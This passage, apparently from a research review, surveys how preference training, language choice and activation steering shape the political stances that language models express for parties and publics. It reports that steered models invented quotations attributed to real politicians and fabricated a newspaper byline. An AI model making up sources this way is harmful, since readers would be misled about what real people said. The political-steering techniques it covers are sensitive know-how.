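DPO multiplies the reference odds of "yes" by (party's odds / rivals' odds)^(1/β). With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10, so a modest difference between the parties becomes near unanimity in the model's answers. ORPO stays close to the true 60% because its fine-tuning term pulls it back toward that share. Increasing λ to 1 weakens this pull, and with rivals at 80% the share of "yes" would fall to 46%.

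These percentages indicate only the direction of the error, because real training stops well before these minimums and real answers are texts. Hong and colleagues found that, for one small model, repeated answers to the same prompt were more alike with ORPO than with DPO (average similarity of 0.89 against 0.80), while answers to different prompts were less alike (0.52 against 0.60). If the same holds for party prompts, ORPO would separate the parties well but make each party's answers too similar to one another.

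When a party and its rivals have the same split of opinion, the pairs contain no information about stance, so the model can learn only style from them. One party's candidates may write in slogans and another's in long sentences full of legal terms. A model could then lower its loss, and reduce the word overlap between parties, without getting any positions right. To check for this, researchers could have one model rewrite both comments in a pair in the same plain style and see whether the trained model still prefers the comment from the correct party.

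Smartvote also records whether each candidate answered yes or no, so developers could drop pairs in which both candidates gave the same answer, since these teach only style. The distortion in the table would remain, because it comes entirely from pairs with different answers.

The sizes of the parties also matter. Suppose one party has 80 comments on an issue, another has 20, and each comment is the chosen answer in one pair. A comment from the small party is then the rejected answer four times on average, compared with 0.25 times for a comment from the large party. Any effect of the training that spreads beyond the party label therefore works against the small party. The effect would be small in the Swiss data, where the largest party wrote only about 15% of the comments, but the imbalance could be serious in a two-party system or a small language community. When there are several parties,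 it would help to draw the rival party first and then one of its comments.

### Choosing a belief before writing

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, studied the effect of DPO when a group's preferences are divided. If some members prefer answer A to B and others prefer B to A, the two kinds of pair push the model in opposite directions, and the more common kind has the larger effect. In their experiments, the reward gap between chosen and rejected answers grew for majority views. For minority views the gap was negative and kept falling, so the model moved further from the answers the minority had chosen.

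Their alternative, group distributional preference optimisation (GDPO), has the model state a belief b, such as "somewhat good job", before it writes:

p(y | x) = Σ_b p(y | b, x) · p(b | x)

Training then has two parts. The first fits p(b | x), the probability of each belief, to the group's survey percentages. The second applies the DPO loss to p(y | b, x), so answers are compared only for a given belief. An answer that supports the policy and one that opposes it no longer compete for the same prompt, because each is correct for a different belief.

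The researchers took questions from GlobalOpinionQA, along with the percentage of people who chose each answer in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. GPT-3.5 rewrote the questions as conversation and wrote a reply for each survey answer. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon distance between the distribution of Pythia-2.8B's answers and the country's actual distribution, where zero is a perfect match.

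| Country | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

With DPO, the match was nearly three times worse than with fine-tuning alone, as expected from the calculation for a divided party. GDPO improved the match in all three countries. The pattern was the same for the smaller GPT-2 Large.

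The written answers were much less reliable than the beliefs. GPT-4o checked whether each reply expressed the belief the model had just generated, and even with GDPO only 57% to 59% of Pythia's replies did. A model can therefore generate beliefs in the right proportions and still produce a misleading set of answers. Both models are old and small, and replies from newer ones would probably match the generated belief more often.

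GDPO also requires a separate model for each group and data in which the beliefs are explicit. Smartvote data would suit it, since candidates choose among "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" and "no" before they comment. A Swiss version could match how each party's candidates split on that scale and then train on comments that fit the chosen answer. Researchers would still have to show that this works with one model for all parties.

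### Pairs written by a model

Developers can avoid accidental differences in style by having a model write both answers. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, did this to move Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to the left or right:

1. They collected posts from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and from Reddit forums aligned with the Democrats.
2. Llama 3 70B removed posts that were irrelevant or didn't fit the intended ideology.
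3. For each remaining post, Llama 3 70B wrote an instruction, an answer that fitted the ideology and an answer that contradicted it.
4. The researchers trained an adapter with DPO on about 2,800 right-leaning or 2,300 left-leaning pairs.

The two answers can be almost identical apart from the stance. In one right-leaning pair about President Biden's policies, both answers begin with the same clause, but the chosen one then describes "devastating consequences" and the rejected one "positive consequences". Such a pair isolates the stance far better than two comments by different politicians do.

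The position itself, however, is Llama's portrayal of what a conservative thinks. In another pair, the chosen answer expresses trust in Fox News and Breitbart, and the rejected one expresses trust in the New York Times and the BBC. Training on such examples can build a stereotype into the model's weights.

PoliTune's tests couldn't detect that problem. GPT-4 rated the models' answers to five prompts from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right), and the models also took the Political Compass Test. Both tests showed the models moving in the intended direction. But two of the five prompts were the same question about ideology, two others asked about Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, and PoliTune didn't compare the models' answers with those of any real group. It therefore shows that a few thousand synthetic pairs can steer a model, but it doesn't show that the steered model represents any real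 group's views.

*Digital Pantheon* based only the preferred answer in each pair on real party material. Gemma 3 27B turned each commitment in a Flemish party's manifesto into a citizen's question and a first-person answer. It then wrote a rejected answer that either argued from an opposing ideology or avoided taking a position. The evasive answers are meant to train the model not to dodge questions. The Swiss pairs don't address this habit, since candidates rarely write like a cautious chatbot. But the model may also learn to invent a firm view on issues where the party has none.

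Training on slanted synthetic text most reduces accuracy for the side the text leaves out. Berdoz and colleagues fine-tuned models of political candidates on arguments written by a larger Llama model, and in one test they had it write only progressive arguments. The models of right-wing candidates became clearly less accurate, while those of left-wing candidates didn't consistently improve. Using only conservative arguments had the opposite effect, though a weaker one. Anyone who generates rival answers should therefore check accuracy separately for each party.

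### Preferences that leak into other topics

If preference pairs can teach style along with substance, they might also teach things nobody intended. For example, people in one country may prefer certain kinds of answers to harmless questions, and a model trained on those preferences might also pick up the country's political opinions.

An experiment tested this by using DPO to train four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one each for the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. Each copy trained on about 600 pairs of replies scored by raters in its country, all from conversations without a set political or moral topic. The rater's highest-scored reply was the chosen answer and the lowest-scored was the rejected one. The four models then answered questions from GlobalOpinionQA.

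| Raters' country | Similarity to own country's opinions, minus average similarity to the other three |
|---|---|
| United States | +0.022 |
| United Kingdom | +0.021 |
| Mexico | −0.016 |
| Chile | −0.033 |

None of these differences was statistically reliable. All four models were closest to American and British opinion regardless of who had rated the replies, which suggests that the original training data was the main influence.

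The American version used slightly more colons, and the British version used more question marks. But a classifier using 22 such stylistic features identified the right version only 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance.

The result is mildly reassuring for party training, because it suggests that a few hundred neutral pairs don't carry a hidden ideology. It can't rule out leakage in general, because the model was tiny, the pairs were few, and the raters chose between chatbot replies instead of writing their own. Party comments are also openly political and far more numerous. A fairer test would train a model on party comments about some issues, such as taxes, and measure whether its positions on unrelated issues, such as animal welfare, move towards the party's actual positions or towards a stereotype of them.

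### Contrast without a rival's text

A model can also learn from contrasts among its own answers. Berdoz and colleagues did this with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to a survey question, each with a short line of reasoning, and a program scores them. Matching the real candidate's answer earns 1 point, correct formatting earns up to 1 point, and reasoning of the wrong length incurs a small penalty. The program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely.

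This avoids the problem with rivals who agree, because an answer counts as wrong only if it differs from the candidate's own. Fine-tuning followed by GRPO raised the Smartvote score from 63.4 to 66.9 for Llama and from 67.6 to 70.7 for Magistral. However, the models did worse on centrist and right-wing candidates than on left-wing ones. The reward depends only on the final choice, and some of the reasoning was odd. For example, one left-wing candidate's model produced the argument against new Swiss nuclear power plants that they might contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons.

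Contrastive decoding needs no training. Like guidance with training labels, it exaggerates the difference between the next-token scores under two conditions. The original form subtracts a weak model's log-probabilities from a strong model's, which removes generic phrasing, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *Steer Model beyond Assistant* uses one model with two system prompts, the persona and the default assistant. The calculation is the same as for guidance, with γ = 1 + α, so α = 0 leaves the scores under the persona prompt unchanged. *PromptCD* (2026) contrasts a prompt that encourages a behaviour with one that discourages it. For parties, the two prompts could name the SP and the SVP.

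Such a contrast would have the same flaw as rival pairs. If the model supports a proposal 60% of the time under one party's name and 80% under the other's, setting α to 1 reduces the first party's support to 36%. A contrast with the default assistant has a similar effect. If a party's real support were 40% and the default assistant's were 90%, the party's support would drop to 5%.

Contrastive decoding's usual safeguard wouldn't prevent this. It allows only tokens whose original probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's, such as a tenth. That keeps out nonsense words, but "yes" at 60% and "no" at 40% would both pass. The method also doubles the computation for every answer, but unlike training, it lets a user change α for each question.

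## Language as a condition

Multilingual models usually answer in the language of the prompt, so the prompt's language is a condition that the user may not have meant to set. Language can be an instruction about the form of the answer, as when the Swiss prompts specified a language for the reply. It can also be evidence about the speaker, since someone who writes in Polish probably has ties to Poland.

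### When the stance should change

If the prompt names a party, the language should normally affect only the wording. A party has one official position on nuclear power, so its German and French answers should agree:

p(stance | q, party, German) = p(stance | q, party, French)

The rule is different for simulated party members, whose views may vary by region. If 70% of a party's German-speaking candidates support a proposal and only 50% of its French-speaking candidates do, a faithful model should reproduce that gap.

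A change of stance can also be right when the prompt names no party and the user wants the view of a national public. But the language of a prompt doesn't precisely identify a public. Suppose 40% of people in one Spanish-speaking country support a policy and 80% in another do. If a model has only the prompt's language to go on and gives both countries equal weight, it will support the policy 60% of the time, which is wrong for both. Naming the country avoids this problem.

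### Five Western languages, few differences

In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó tested whether models express different political opinions in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. In all five languages, they used the same 239 statements from voting advice applications that Ceron and colleagues had used to study rewording.

They started with 15 instruction-tuned models and sampled 30 answers to each of 72 wordings of every statement, for a total of 516,240 answers per model and language. They kept only the models that passed, on average, at least half of six robustness tests, which checked for stable answers under changes such as paraphrasing and negation. Six models qualified: Phi-3.5 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Aya 23 8B, Mixtral 8x7B, Command R 35B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The nine they excluded included all four bilingual models, each built for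 English and one other language.

For each policy issue, the researchers counted an answer in favour as +1 and an answer against as −1, then averaged them, so 24 answers in favour and 6 against gave a score of 0.6. They then combined the scores for eight issues, such as environmental protection and migration, into an overall position on a left-to-right scale.

The models' overall political position in each of the other four languages did not differ significantly from their position in English. Among the separate issues, the main exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. Taken individually, only Command R, Aya 23 and GPT-3.5 differed significantly between languages, and only on environmental protection and the welfare state. The choice of model mattered much more than the language. Surveys show considerable differences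 in average political position between European countries, so switching languages did not make the models resemble the public in the corresponding countries.

Changes on single questions can cancel out in these averages, which may be why Barmettler found that some models voted inconsistently across languages on individual Swiss referenda. Language also shifted political compass scores slightly in the 14-language test by Debevc and colleagues.

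### Training in English to see what moves

A model that gives similar answers in five languages may have one set of opinions that it expresses in all of them, or a separate set for each language. Separate sets might agree because developers applied similar safety training in each language. If someone changes the model's opinions using English alone, its answers in the other languages should also change with one shared set, but not with separate sets.

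| Hypothesis | Before training | After political training in English only |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions transfer between languages | Same stance in all languages | The stance moves in all languages |
| Each language has separate opinions | Same or different stances | The stance moves only in English |

Weeber and colleagues therefore used DPO to train left-wing and right-wing versions of Phi-3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning statements from English-language party manifestos in seven countries, including the United States, Britain and South Africa. Each statement appeared with the answer options in both orders, which made 20,000 examples per version.

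For a left-wing statement, such as a call for market regulation, the chosen answer agreed in the left-wing version and disagreed in the right-wing one. For a right-wing statement, this was reversed. The chosen answers in each version therefore agreed and disagreed equally often, so a model couldn't succeed by always agreeing.

The opinions moved by similar amounts in all five languages. They moved further to the right than to the left because both models had started on the left. The Phi versions showed no significant differences between languages, while the right-wing Llama version showed one, on the welfare state. When the models wrote short opinionated texts instead of choosing an answer, their stances generally shifted in the intended direction too, although most of the texts still leaned left.

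This is good evidence for transfer, at least from English to the other four languages. If the model had separate opinions for each language, training on English manifestos should have left the Italian answers unchanged. The experiment can't show whether training in Italian would change the English answers as much. English dominates the training data of most models and may work as a kind of first language inside them, in which case transfer into English could be weaker.

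The training also seems to have affected the form of the answers. The share that clearly agreed or disagreed fell from 99.4% to 96.3% in English, but from 98.1% to 86.5% in French and from 97.8% to 87.0% in Spanish. These comparisons are inexact because the figures before and after training cover different sets of models. The researchers suggest that some replies may have been in English, which the program that sorted the answers couldn't recognise. A developer who trains a model in one language should therefore check that it still replies properly in others.

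### Disputes where language matters more

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues found much larger language effects in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*. They asked nine models about 24 issues, mostly international disputes and human rights questions, and translated the prompts for 18 of the issues. On seven issues the opposing sides speak different languages, and the seven models that could handle the translations answered in both. The stance reversed with the language in 18 of these 49 model-issue pairs (36.7%). For example, GPT-4o-mini supported Greece's claims in the Aegean Sea when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish.

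Among those seven models, translation changed 30 stances, compared with 27 for adding an argument against the model's position and 15 for reframing the question. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers translated only 18 of the issues, but for disputes with two languages they counted a change if the answer in either language differed from the English one.

A reversal also doesn't have to mean a large shift. The models were asked which side was justified, so a model almost evenly divided between Greece and Turkey could switch sides after a small shift. A model's stance can also shift a lot without reversing. All seven models supported Ukraine in the war that began in 2022, whether the prompt was in English, Russian or Ukrainian.

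In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements in 112 languages. The balance score is average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, so −100 is the most pro-Ukrainian result possible. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but more strongly in some than in others. The score was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin.

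Chupilkin also gave each country the average score of its official languages. Countries with more Russia-leaning scores tended to have more favorable public opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41 donors).

However, some of the variation may come from how well the models understand a language. A model that strongly agrees with one set of statements and rejects the other scores far from zero, while one that barely understands them and rates everything 50 scores zero. The score closest to zero was −27.3, in Sango, which is spoken mainly in the Central African Republic and has little text online. Poor comprehension could be mistaken for sympathy for Russia in Sango, but it can't plausibly explain the scores in Russian or Mandarin.

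### English and Chinese

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, separated the effect of the prompt's language from that of the country where a model was developed. They collected 30 issues related to China and 30 related to the United States from news reports in both countries. Two American and two Chinese models then completed writing tasks, such as drafting a letter or outlining a report, on each issue in English and Chinese. Each model received 36,000 prompts. Another model, checked against human labels, classified each text as in favour, against or neutral.

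The table shows the percentage of texts in favour minus the percentage against, calculated from their results.

| Model (origin) | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (US) | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
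| Qwen 3 (China) | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

On issues related to China, every model was more favourable when prompted in Chinese, and three of the four went from mostly negative to mostly positive. On issues related to the United States, prompts in Chinese made the Chinese models more critical but the American models slightly more favourable. The US list included topics such as closer ties between China and Russia in opposition to the United States, where a favourable text takes China's side, so the American models did not necessarily become more pro-American.

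Language changed the distribution of stances somewhat more than model origin did (an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.066 against 0.056). Language mattered most for issues such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance and China's handling of Covid-19. Origin mattered more for US economic policy and US influence in Latin America. "Origin" covers everything that differs between the developers, including training data and safety training, so the comparison can't show which is responsible.

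### Training data as a likely cause

A plausible explanation is that a prompt in a given language draws more on what the model read in that language. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced this for Chinese state media. In a widely used collection of training text, 1.64% of the Chinese documents closely matched articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword.

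They then gave Llama 2 13B extra pretraining on articles scripted by the Chinese government. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Other Chinese news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect, so the generally more positive tone of Chinese text doesn't fully explain the effect of the scripted articles.

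The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script of the articles, followed by traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with it. The model's answers in English also changed.

This differs from the nearly uniform shift that Weeber and colleagues found after training in English. Their five languages share an alphabet and many word parts, so shared tokens could explain both results. But the methods also differed, because Weeber and colleagues trained models to agree or disagree with policy statements, while the other team trained a model to continue news articles. A direct test would apply the same preference training in English and measure the shift in Chinese, Arabic and Italian.

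### Issue, language pair and origin

Switching between English and Chinese has little effect on general moral values, so the distance between languages can't be the whole explanation. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires on values to ten American and ten Chinese models, varying the prompt's language and the persona's nationality. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

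On the questionnaire about actions such as divorce and euthanasia, the models' answers were closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's by 0.30, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of answers. Matching the prompt's language to the public being compared raised similarity by only 0.042, and matching the persona's nationality raised it by 0.038. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) repeated its English prompts about everyday customs in the local languages of 16 societies, and every model still made the societies look more alike than they are.

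The type of issue therefore seems to matter most. Every Western language contains texts on both sides of debates about taxes and welfare, but Turkish and Greek texts about the Aegean Sea are more likely to favour different countries. State control of the media can make a language's texts even more one-sided. In an audit of 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within the country, Waight and colleagues found that where the press was less free, models tended to describe governments more favourably in the local language than in English.

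This account does not explain some results. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek was more biased towards Beijing's position on Taiwan in English than in Chinese, the opposite of what the mix of training text would predict. The study suggests that the developer may have tuned the English answers for foreign audiences, but calls this speculative.

Researchers also disagree about whether a model's country of origin changes the size of the language effect. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text. Framing in line with the Chinese state appeared in 16.0% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of answers to English ones, and the shift was nearly constant across model families. In Lim and Röttger's results for issues related to China, however, the shift was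 more than twice as large for DeepSeek as for Llama.

### Conditioning a model in several languages

Switching between Western languages has too little effect on a model's general left-right ideology to replace a persona, so asking in French is no substitute for naming the French public in the prompt.

Transfer between languages helps party training when one language has little data. The Swiss data had very few training comments in Italian, so a model would probably have to learn most of a party's positions from the German and French ones. But transfer also means that a developer can't rely on separate German and French training texts to preserve real differences between a party's German-speaking and French-speaking candidates. Adding the candidate's region to the prompt might work better, because the model could then learn the difference from an explicit label.

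Prompts about international disputes need separate tests in each language, even when they name a party for the model to represent. None of the dispute studies gave the models a party to represent, so they don't show whether naming one would outweigh the effect of the language.

A researcher can find out by testing every combination of party and language and comparing the answers. The average effect of language isn't enough, as this invented example shows.

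| Party in the prompt | Support, German prompt | Support, French prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Party A | 70% | 60% |
| Party B | 30% | 40% |

The gap between the parties is 40 percentage points in German and 20 in French, so the party's name has half as much effect on the French answers. Average support doesn't show this difference because it is 50% in both languages.

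## Party identity inside the model and steering through it

Naming a party in the prompt steers a model's stance only if the model connects the name to the party's views. Researchers who have the model's weights can instead read and change its activations. This method works on a finished model, whereas developers have to build the separate channel in Mancelle-3B during pretraining.

### Finding a direction and moving along it

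Suppose a researcher feeds a model many texts by Republicans and Democrats and records the activations h at one layer. The simplest way to find a direction for party is to subtract one average from the other:

v = μ_R − μ_D

Lu and colleagues built their Assistant Axis from averages in the same way. The alternative is a probe, which learns a weight for each number in h so that the weighted sum predicts the party:

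p(Republican | h) = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and the weights w are the direction.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the methods differ. In this invented example, the first number mostly reflects something other than the party, such as how formal the text is, and the second depends only on the party.

| Text | Activations | Score along the difference of averages, (1, 1) | Score along the probe's direction, (0, 1) |
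|---|---|---|---|
| Republican, formal | (5, 1) | 6 | 1 |
| Republican, informal | (−3, 1) | −2 | 1 |
| Democratic, formal | (3, −1) | 2 | −1 |
| Democratic, informal | (−5, −1) | −6 | −1 |

The Republican average is (1, 1) and the Democratic average is (−1, −1), so the difference points along (1, 1). Scoring texts along this direction ranks the Republican text above the Democratic one in only three of the four possible pairs, because the first number, formality, also affects the score. The probe ignores that number and orders all four pairs correctly. The AUC is the share of pairs ordered correctly. It is 0.75 for the difference of averages and 1 for the probe, while guessing would give 0.5.

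Steering adds a multiple of the direction v to h while the model writes, giving h′ = h + αv. With v = (0, 1) and α = 2, the formal Democratic text moves from (3, −1) to (3, 1), and the probe now classifies it as Republican.

To remove the direction, which researchers call ablation, they subtract the part of h that lies along it. If v has a length of 1, the formula is:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

This sets the second number to zero in all four texts, so the probe can no longer distinguish the parties. But the first number still averages 1 for Republicans and −1 for Democrats. A new probe using only this number would order three of the four pairs correctly, so removing one direction doesn't necessarily remove all information about the party.

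### A left-right direction from lawmakers' votes

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, found directions of this kind for American politics. They used the open chat models Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, each with 7 billion parameters. They asked each model to write a statement by each of 552 politicians, nearly all of them members of the 2019–2021 Congress, and recorded the activations just before the statement began.

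They then trained probes to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from voting records and which runs from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). They trained one probe for every attention head, a component that carries information between tokens. Llama 2 has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so it needed 1,024 probes. For activations xᵢ and score yᵢ of politician i, each probe minimised:

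Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ · xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

The second term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns.

The probe on the best head in each model ranked politicians it had not seen in training, and its ranking correlated with the real one at about 0.85. Shuffling the scores among the politicians reduced the best correlation to around 0.15. More flexible, non-linear probes did about as well as linear ones, which supports the idea that the models represent ideology as a direction.

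A politician's name was almost the only information in these prompts, so the probes might have picked up facts the models had memorised about individuals. Kim and colleagues therefore applied the same probes, without further training, to prompts that asked for statements from 400 American news outlets. The predictions correlated with analysts' ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.80 for Llama 2, 0.76 for Mistral and 0.72 for Vicuna. This shows that the direction isn't limited to politicians, although the models' training data could also have described the slant of well-known outlets.

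The researchers then steered the models by adding ασθ to the chosen heads at every token, where σ is now the typical spread of the activations. They generated 1,134 essays on nine issues and had GPT-4o rate them from liberal to conservative. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with the average ratings of ten people from across the political spectrum.

Higher values of α produced more conservative essays in all three models. The correlation between α and the rating was 0.61 for Llama 2 but only about 0.4 for the other two, so the stance of many essays did not shift as intended. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and least well on free speech and trust in science. Changes to the middle and last layers had almost no effect, and values of α above 30 or below −30 made the text incoherent.

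### One direction from 190,491 tweets

Voting records show where politicians stand but not how they talk. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) instead used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, each labelled with the author's party. The model was the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

When prompted to name the author's party, the model was right for 64.4% of the tweets. Probes trained on its activations did much better. Their AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first five of the model's 32 layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14, and changed little after that. The model's accuracy and the probes' AUC aren't directly comparable, because many tweets give no hint of party. Such tweets count as errors when the model has to guess, but they lower the AUC less.

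Other work also places political information around the middle of a model. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) had models adopt liberal and conservative personas and recorded how they represented the 10,000 most common English words. The arrangement of the words became consistent with the persona only after the halfway point of the model.

Tam chose layer 18 for steering because the signal is stable there and the change can still affect later layers. At this layer, the probe's AUC was 0.945, or 0.935 in a stricter test on tweets held back from training. The difference of averages had an AUC of only 0.715.

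*The Amplifying Mirror* interprets this gap as a sign that partisanship occupies more than one dimension. That may be true, but variation unrelated to party can cause such a gap on its own. In the four-text example, the difference of averages also does much worse than the probe, even though a single direction separates the parties perfectly.

The tweets may also have made the task easier. If tweets by the same politician appear in both the training and the test data, that person's writing habits can help the probe classify them. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on politicians who were not in the training data.

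### Reversals, changes of style and invented quotations

Tam tested the direction on 150 unfinished sentences, most of them about disputed policies. The added vector was 15% to 30% as long as the activations. The table summarizes four of the published examples.

| Start of sentence | Pushed left | Pushed right | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Medicare for All would" | cover every American, "more equitable and effective" | "be a nightmare for taxpayers" | "be a step back for patient care" |
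| "Repealing Obamacare would" | be "reckless", attributed to a Democratic senator | raise costs for sick people, citing health charities | cause a public health crisis |
| "Packing the Supreme Court would be" | a "grave threat", attributed to Barack Obama | "a power grab by Trump" | "a disaster for American democracy" |
| "Bernie Sanders represents" | the party's progressive wing, "a champion of the working class" | "the radical left" | Vermont in the Senate |

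Steering reversed the stance of the Medicare sentence but changed only the style of the Obamacare sentence, where both versions oppose repeal but cite different authorities. The Supreme Court sentence fits neither pattern, because adding justices was mainly a Democratic idea, yet steering to the left produced an attack on it.

Only three of the five published examples, the sentences about Medicare, Sanders and the minimum wage, clearly moved in the expected direction when pushed either way. Tam's companion paper, *The Neutral Mask*, acknowledges that a push sometimes had the opposite effect. The results for all 150 sentences include examples and patterns but no counts, so it isn't clear how often this happened.

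The invented quotations are the most serious problem. Even the weakest push to the right produced a specific forecast of tax increases and attributed it to a real Republican congressman. Tam could not trace the steered quotations to anything the named people had said. Because the speakers were usually on the political side that the quotations supported, a reader would have little reason to doubt the quotations. Anyone using the output to present a party's views would have to check every source.

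Even with the direction removed, the model invented a newspaper byline, with a date and time, for the Supreme Court sentence, so steering isn't the only cause of made-up sources.

Steering also changed some answers to non-political questions. When asked for the best places to move to in the United States, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and cities including Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa when steered right. Its advice on cars and home energy stayed much the same. The direction therefore carries cultural associations as well as policy positions, so a developer who uses it to change the model's stance on taxes may also change its advice on unrelated topics.

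### Why removing the direction did not guarantee neutrality

Removing a single partisan direction from the model left neutral text about Bernie Sanders, but the Medicare sentence kept a conservative slant and the Obamacare sentence kept a left-leaning one. This suggests that one direction does not contain all of the model's partisanship.

*The Amplifying Mirror* offers three explanations, which could all be true. The model's default lean may be spread throughout its weights, so that no single direction contains it. Partisanship may also occupy several directions, so removing one leaves the others, just as the first number in the four-text example still carries party information. Finally, later layers may rebuild the removed signal from other parts of the activations.

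Fourth, zero may not be the neutral point. In *The Neutral Mask*, the same model's activations for 84 varied sentences had an average score of 0.169 along this direction, and almost all the scores were positive. Removing the direction sets every score to zero, which moves most of these sentences towards the Democratic side. Setting each score to the average for neutral text instead would be a fairer test.

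A single left-right direction can also mix separate ideas. An authoritarian left-winger, for example, has no obvious place on an axis that combines economic and social views. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn of this problem in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* and look for several political dimensions instead of one.

A poor measure can make removal look more successful than it is. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, used steering vectors to reduce political bias in two open models. With vectors combined from several layers, their score for social bias fell by about 50%, but their score for economic bias fell by less than 5%. They calculated the scores by counting keywords:

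bias = (keywords from one side − keywords from the other) / all keywords

The progressive words included "equality" and "rights", and the conservative ones included "traditional" and "heritage". The sentence "Traditional marriage matters more than equality" contains one word from each list, so it would count as perfectly unbiased. A vector that merely made the model avoid all these words would also appear to remove its bias.

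### The same model before and after instruction tuning

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to see how instruction tuning affected the partisan direction. Tam gave both versions the same 84 sentence openings, some political and some not, and measured their activations along the direction derived from the tweets.

| Measure | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
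|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest score | −0.50 and 1.25 | −0.01 and 0.39 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 0.235 | 0.070 |
| Different internal features active across all sentences | 706 | 244 |
| Typical text about a political topic | Takes a side | Lists several perspectives |

The base model completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the voice of that conservative think tank. The instruction-tuned version described the organisation from the outside and listed its positions. The scores are harder to compare than the texts because Tam found the direction in the instruction-tuned model, so a given score may not have the same political meaning in the base model.

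A positive score doesn't always mean a right-wing position, even in the instruction-tuned model. The model's text was balanced, but its average score was 0.169, more than twice the Republican tweets' average of 0.080. Democratic tweets averaged −0.086. To find out why the model scored so high, Tam broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, the same kind of tool that supplied Mancelle-3B's features. About two-thirds of the average score was a constant that came from the tweets used to train the autoencoder. Most of what the features added came from one that responds to formal writing with numbered points and statistics. Republicans had written 18 of the 20 tweets that activated this feature most strongly. A probe trained on tweets can therefore give a chatbot's text a Republican score because of its numbered lists.

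Tam also identified five features with recognisable political content, such as attacks on the Biden administration or support for voting rights. Some activated in the base model, but none activated in the instruction-tuned model on any of the 84 sentences.

The next experiment steered both models with one feature at a time while they completed 12 sentences. With the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the instruction-tuned model neutrally described their purpose. *The Neutral Mask* concludes that instruction tuning left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the text the model generates.

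"Cut" is probably too strong, because the first study did produce partisan text by pushing the same instruction-tuned model along the full direction. The studies' results may differ because the pushes differed in strength. The strongest push along the anti-Biden feature moved the score by 1.46, while an equally long push along the full direction moved it by 12. The studies may also have given the model the sentences in different formats, since its completions often read like news articles in the first study and like a chatbot's replies in the second.

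The average Republican and Democratic tweets are 0.166 apart, so the push of 1.46 was almost nine times that gap and the push of 12 was about 72 times. Changing a model's text by pushing its activations this far doesn't prove that the model relies on the direction when it answers ordinary questions.

### A map of groups that the answers barely use

The distinction between what a model represents and what it uses is the subject of Robbani's study of Mistral-7B. It covered 169 American groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. The comparison took three steps:

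1. For each pair of groups, calculate how far apart their real survey answers are, averaged over up to 300 questions.
2. Describe each group to the model in a prompt and measure how far apart the resulting activations are.
3. Rank the pairs by both distances and calculate the correlation between the rankings.

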